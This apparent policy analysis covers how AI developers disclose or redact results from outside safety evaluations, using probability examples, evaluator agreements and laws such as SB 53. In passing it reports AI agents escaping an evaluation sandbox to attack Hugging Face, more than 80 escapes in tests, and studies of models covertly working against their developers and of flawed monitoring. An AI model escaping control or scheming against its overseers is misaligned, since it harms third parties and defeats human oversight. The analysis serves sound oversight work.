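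- If they also block a fifth of favourable ones to protect secrets, a safe model's review ends up blocked 24% of the time and an unsafe model's 60% of the time. The odds then fall by a factor of 0.4, and the probability is 83.9%.

Without the announcement, readers would not know that the fifth review existed, so the developer could block it without making them suspicious. In terms of Dye's theory, the announcement raises the chance that a result exists to nearly 1, so hardly any result is worth hiding.

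Before it knows the findings, the developer has to commit to announcing every review. Otherwise it could announce only the reviews that went well. Even with that commitment, it may choose when to invite evaluators, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good news. A fixed schedule removes that choice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which METR designed to be repeated periodically and not timed to releases.

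Evaluators can keep their own record of the models they examine. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the models the organisation has assessed and its main findings. According to the entry for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo looked at a version of the model but declined to give any formal assessment, so a list of findings alone would have left that model out.

### Redactions that readers can see

Developers have long controlled what outside testers publish about unreleased models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that pre-release test results were covered by a confidentiality agreement or needed its approval, and that it had the final say over what went into its system cards. Testers could publish freely about the released model if they tested it independently.

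If the developer is allowed to edit a report, readers need to know where it did. Suppose outside evaluators find a serious problem in half of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, and the developer removes half of these findings by redacting them as sensitive. If readers can't see the redactions, the report looks clean for 97.5% of safe models and 75% of unsafe ones. A clean report then raises a 50% prior probability that the model is safe to only 56.5%.

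Now suppose the evaluators can declare any redaction that matters to their conclusions, and that 30% of reports with no bad results also need such a redaction to protect a genuine secret.

| What readers see | If safe | If unsafe | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean report, no important redaction | 66.5% | 35% | 65.5% |
| Clean report, important redaction declared | 31% | 40% | 43.7% |
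| Serious problem reported | 2.5% | 25% | 9.1% |

The unredacted report regains its full value as evidence, while the redacted one becomes mild evidence against the model's safety. The developer also has a reason to redact less, because it loses about 22 points for each redaction it declares.

The reviews of 2026 differed on this term. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. The summary described several new vulnerabilities, so OpenAI didn't remove all the bad news, but readers can't assume there were no others.

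The two organisations had better terms for their report on the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work, but the evaluators could discuss how much the redactions mattered.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators more independence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". He proposed letting the developer redact security details, legally privileged material and commercial secrets, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

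In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources, unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and that both were still asking for strict editorial control on October 5. One source said Anthropic's position in some talks seemed to have changed by October 8.

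Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

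In these replies, OpenAI's disclosure rule is close to the declared redactions in the table, provided that evaluators can also say how a redaction affects their conclusions. Anthropic's rule depends on who did the review. A favourable report by a new firm is weaker evidence than the same report by an established one, because Anthropic could have refused to approve an unfavourable version from the new firm. Readers could allow for this if every report stated which terms applied. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and in September Anthropic was still working out how Faculty would report.

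Redaction clauses can't prevent evaluators from softening their own findings. METR and Redwood said that OpenAI's feedback had affected the structure, emphasis and tone of the Hugging Face report, but that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They also admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement in drafting and editing. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord that AI executives signed in September includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

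### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, with limits and unanswered questions |
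| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Depends on terms set for each assessment |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No results about models that stay internal |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

An overseer can treat a publication term as a disclosure rule by asking what would be published if the finding were bad. Apollo's terms with OpenAI do fairly well on this test. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redaction weakens its case. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also refuse access for technical, security or intellectual-property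 reasons, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it could look bad.

Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The report would therefore still contain some sign of a bad finding, even if readers never learned what it was.

Other limits can weaken the evidence in ways a report wouldn't show. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee with bad news might therefore say nothing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.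 OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Transluce's main restriction can skew the published results even though it covers good and bad results alike. If OpenAI keeps a model internal because it did badly, the results for that model will stay private too, so the published results will come from the better models. They can still support a claim about a released model, but not about everything OpenAI runs inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began.

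METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and OpenAI chose the run by its size, a rule that doesn't obviously favour good results. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. Goodfire is the weakest source of outside evidence, because it will mainly help OpenAI improve its models. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

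Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of employee-like access. He notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI gave each assessor different terms and kept the final say over much of the work. The published terms support both criticisms. An overseer can still give real weight to Apollo's reports on the claims Apollo examines, but should treat OpenAI's compliance with its own policies as untested.

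### What the law requires

Voluntary terms last only as long as the developer accepts them. Several jurisdictions have begun to make some disclosure compulsory.

| Rule | What large developers must disclose | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carry out under their own safety frameworks, with results, when they release a model | The public | $1 million per violation |
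| New York's RAISE Act | Their safety protocols, and serious incidents within 72 hours | The public for protocols, the state for incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice | A full safety report on each model | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first US law to regulate frontier developers. The law, which took effect in January 2026, penalises a developer for failing to publish a required document and for making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full text for five years. It must also describe and justify the redactions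 as far as protecting that information allows, so readers should be able to see that something is missing.

The law has a large gap. The duty covers only assessments under the developer's own framework, so a developer that promises fewer tests has fewer results to publish. The developer must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, which should make it harder to drop a promise as quietly as the companies in Zhu's study did. But tests it never promised can stay private, and a summary of results can leave out a great deal.

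SB 53 has a separate rule for incidents, which did not cover the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation when they broke out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

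New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The Code's safety chapter also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Such an auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which outsiders can rarely do. In Congress, audit requirements for frontier developers are still proposals.

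California has also used older laws, suing OpenAI on November 16, the day the company announced its four assessors. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the case rests on unfair competition and public nuisance, and that the state wants $2,500 per violation and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state argues in its complaint that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the extent of its violations, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says that its response has been extensive and transparent, and that the state has singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

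### Whether compulsory disclosure discourages testing

A developer that must publish every result may run fewer tests. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) make this argument in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, and it nearly reverses the usual case for disclosure laws.

In the earlier example, scores from 1 to 5 are equally likely. Suppose that testing is cheap and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has tested. If publication is voluntary, overseers treat silence as a 1, because they assume the developer has tested and would have published a higher score. Testing gives an average score of 3, so a developer tests whenever that costs less than the two extra points are worth to it. Now suppose the law requires developers to publish any result they have. A silent developer must not have tested, so overseers estimate its score at 3. Testing would also give 3 on average but would cost money,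 so the developer stops testing.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) reaches a similar result when readers are less suspicious of silence. If overseers estimate a silent developer's score at 2, a developer that tests and would hide a score of 1 can expect an average estimate of 3.2. Being free to hide bad results makes the test worth running. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of what firms know, but firms may gather less information, and the paper shows that the public can end up worse off.

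The result depends on who pays for the harm. If firms are strictly liable, meaning they must compensate victims even when they took reasonable care, compulsory and voluntary disclosure work equally well. A firm that pays for all the harm gains nothing by hiding the risk. But if it pays only when it was negligent, it can still gain by hiding the risk. An AI developer might also be unable to pay for a catastrophe, so liability alone is a weak answer to the worst risks.

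The more direct answer is to make testing compulsory as well. A company has to run trials before it can sell a new drug, so it can't avoid learning the results by not testing. The same rule for AI would remove the choice in the five-score example. The developer could still test badly, because it is easier to legally require a company to run a test than to require it to try hard to draw out a dangerous ability. This is a good reason for outsiders to design or run the compulsory tests, as the EU Code partly provides.

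The argument for letting developers choose what to publish is stronger for tests that nobody has thought of yet. These tests often matter most, but regulators can't require them in advance, and a developer that had to publish every exploratory result might explore less. SB 53's exemption for behaviour during evaluations therefore makes some sense, because a company shouldn't hesitate to provoke bad behaviour in a sandbox. The exemption makes much less sense once the model has left the sandbox and entered another company's computers.

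### Trade secrets and confidential disclosure to a regulator

Developers can share different amounts of detail with different audiences. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government's contribution to a series by national AI institutes, advises evaluators to distinguish three. The public gets enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under controls, and the developer gets the full details of any weakness it needs to fix. If a dataset is too dangerous to release, ISED suggests explaining how the evaluators built and validated it, perhaps with invented examples.

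*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division, with redacted reports for the public and complete ones for boards, executives and sometimes regulators. It also proposes standard terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Its scale of assurance has four levels, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues consider the top two impossible at present.

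A model's internal workings are one of the things companies most want to protect, and an auditor doesn't always need access to them. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to perform three kinds of audit with varying amounts of access, data and computing power. More data and computing power helped more than access did in measuring whether a model treats two groups equally. But access was decisive in detecting a developer that answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The models in those two experiments were small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to large language models. If they do, a company could keep a model's internals private during routine tests, but an auditor would need to see them to check that the company was reporting the model's real answers.

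Technical methods can reduce what each side has to reveal. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark that used secure computation, which calculates a score without showing either side the other's private material. The calculation itself took just over a minute.

Confidential disclosure helps the regulator most, but it can also help the public if the regulator releases the number of tests and failures, which it can do without revealing prompts, transcripts or methods. Suppose a developer publishes four passes and gives the regulator its complete log. If the regulator confirms that there were only four tests, readers can use the 92.9% figure. If it announces that the model failed two of ten tests, they can calculate 62.9% instead.

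OpenAI's dealings with California show how much a private count can add to what a developer publishes. In September, the public saw only OpenAI's initial list of six cases of concerning behaviour. The company told the attorney general's office about over 80 occasions when agents escaped its control in tests, according to IBTimes UK's description of the state's complaint. Outsiders learned the larger number only because the state went to court. The two counts may use different definitions, and the higher one doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks.

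A regulator can also withhold results for its own reasons, as the reported pause in CAISI's public reports suggests. A law that lets developers report results to the regulator confidentially should therefore require the regulator to publish, on a fixed schedule, how many tests each developer ran and how many its models failed.
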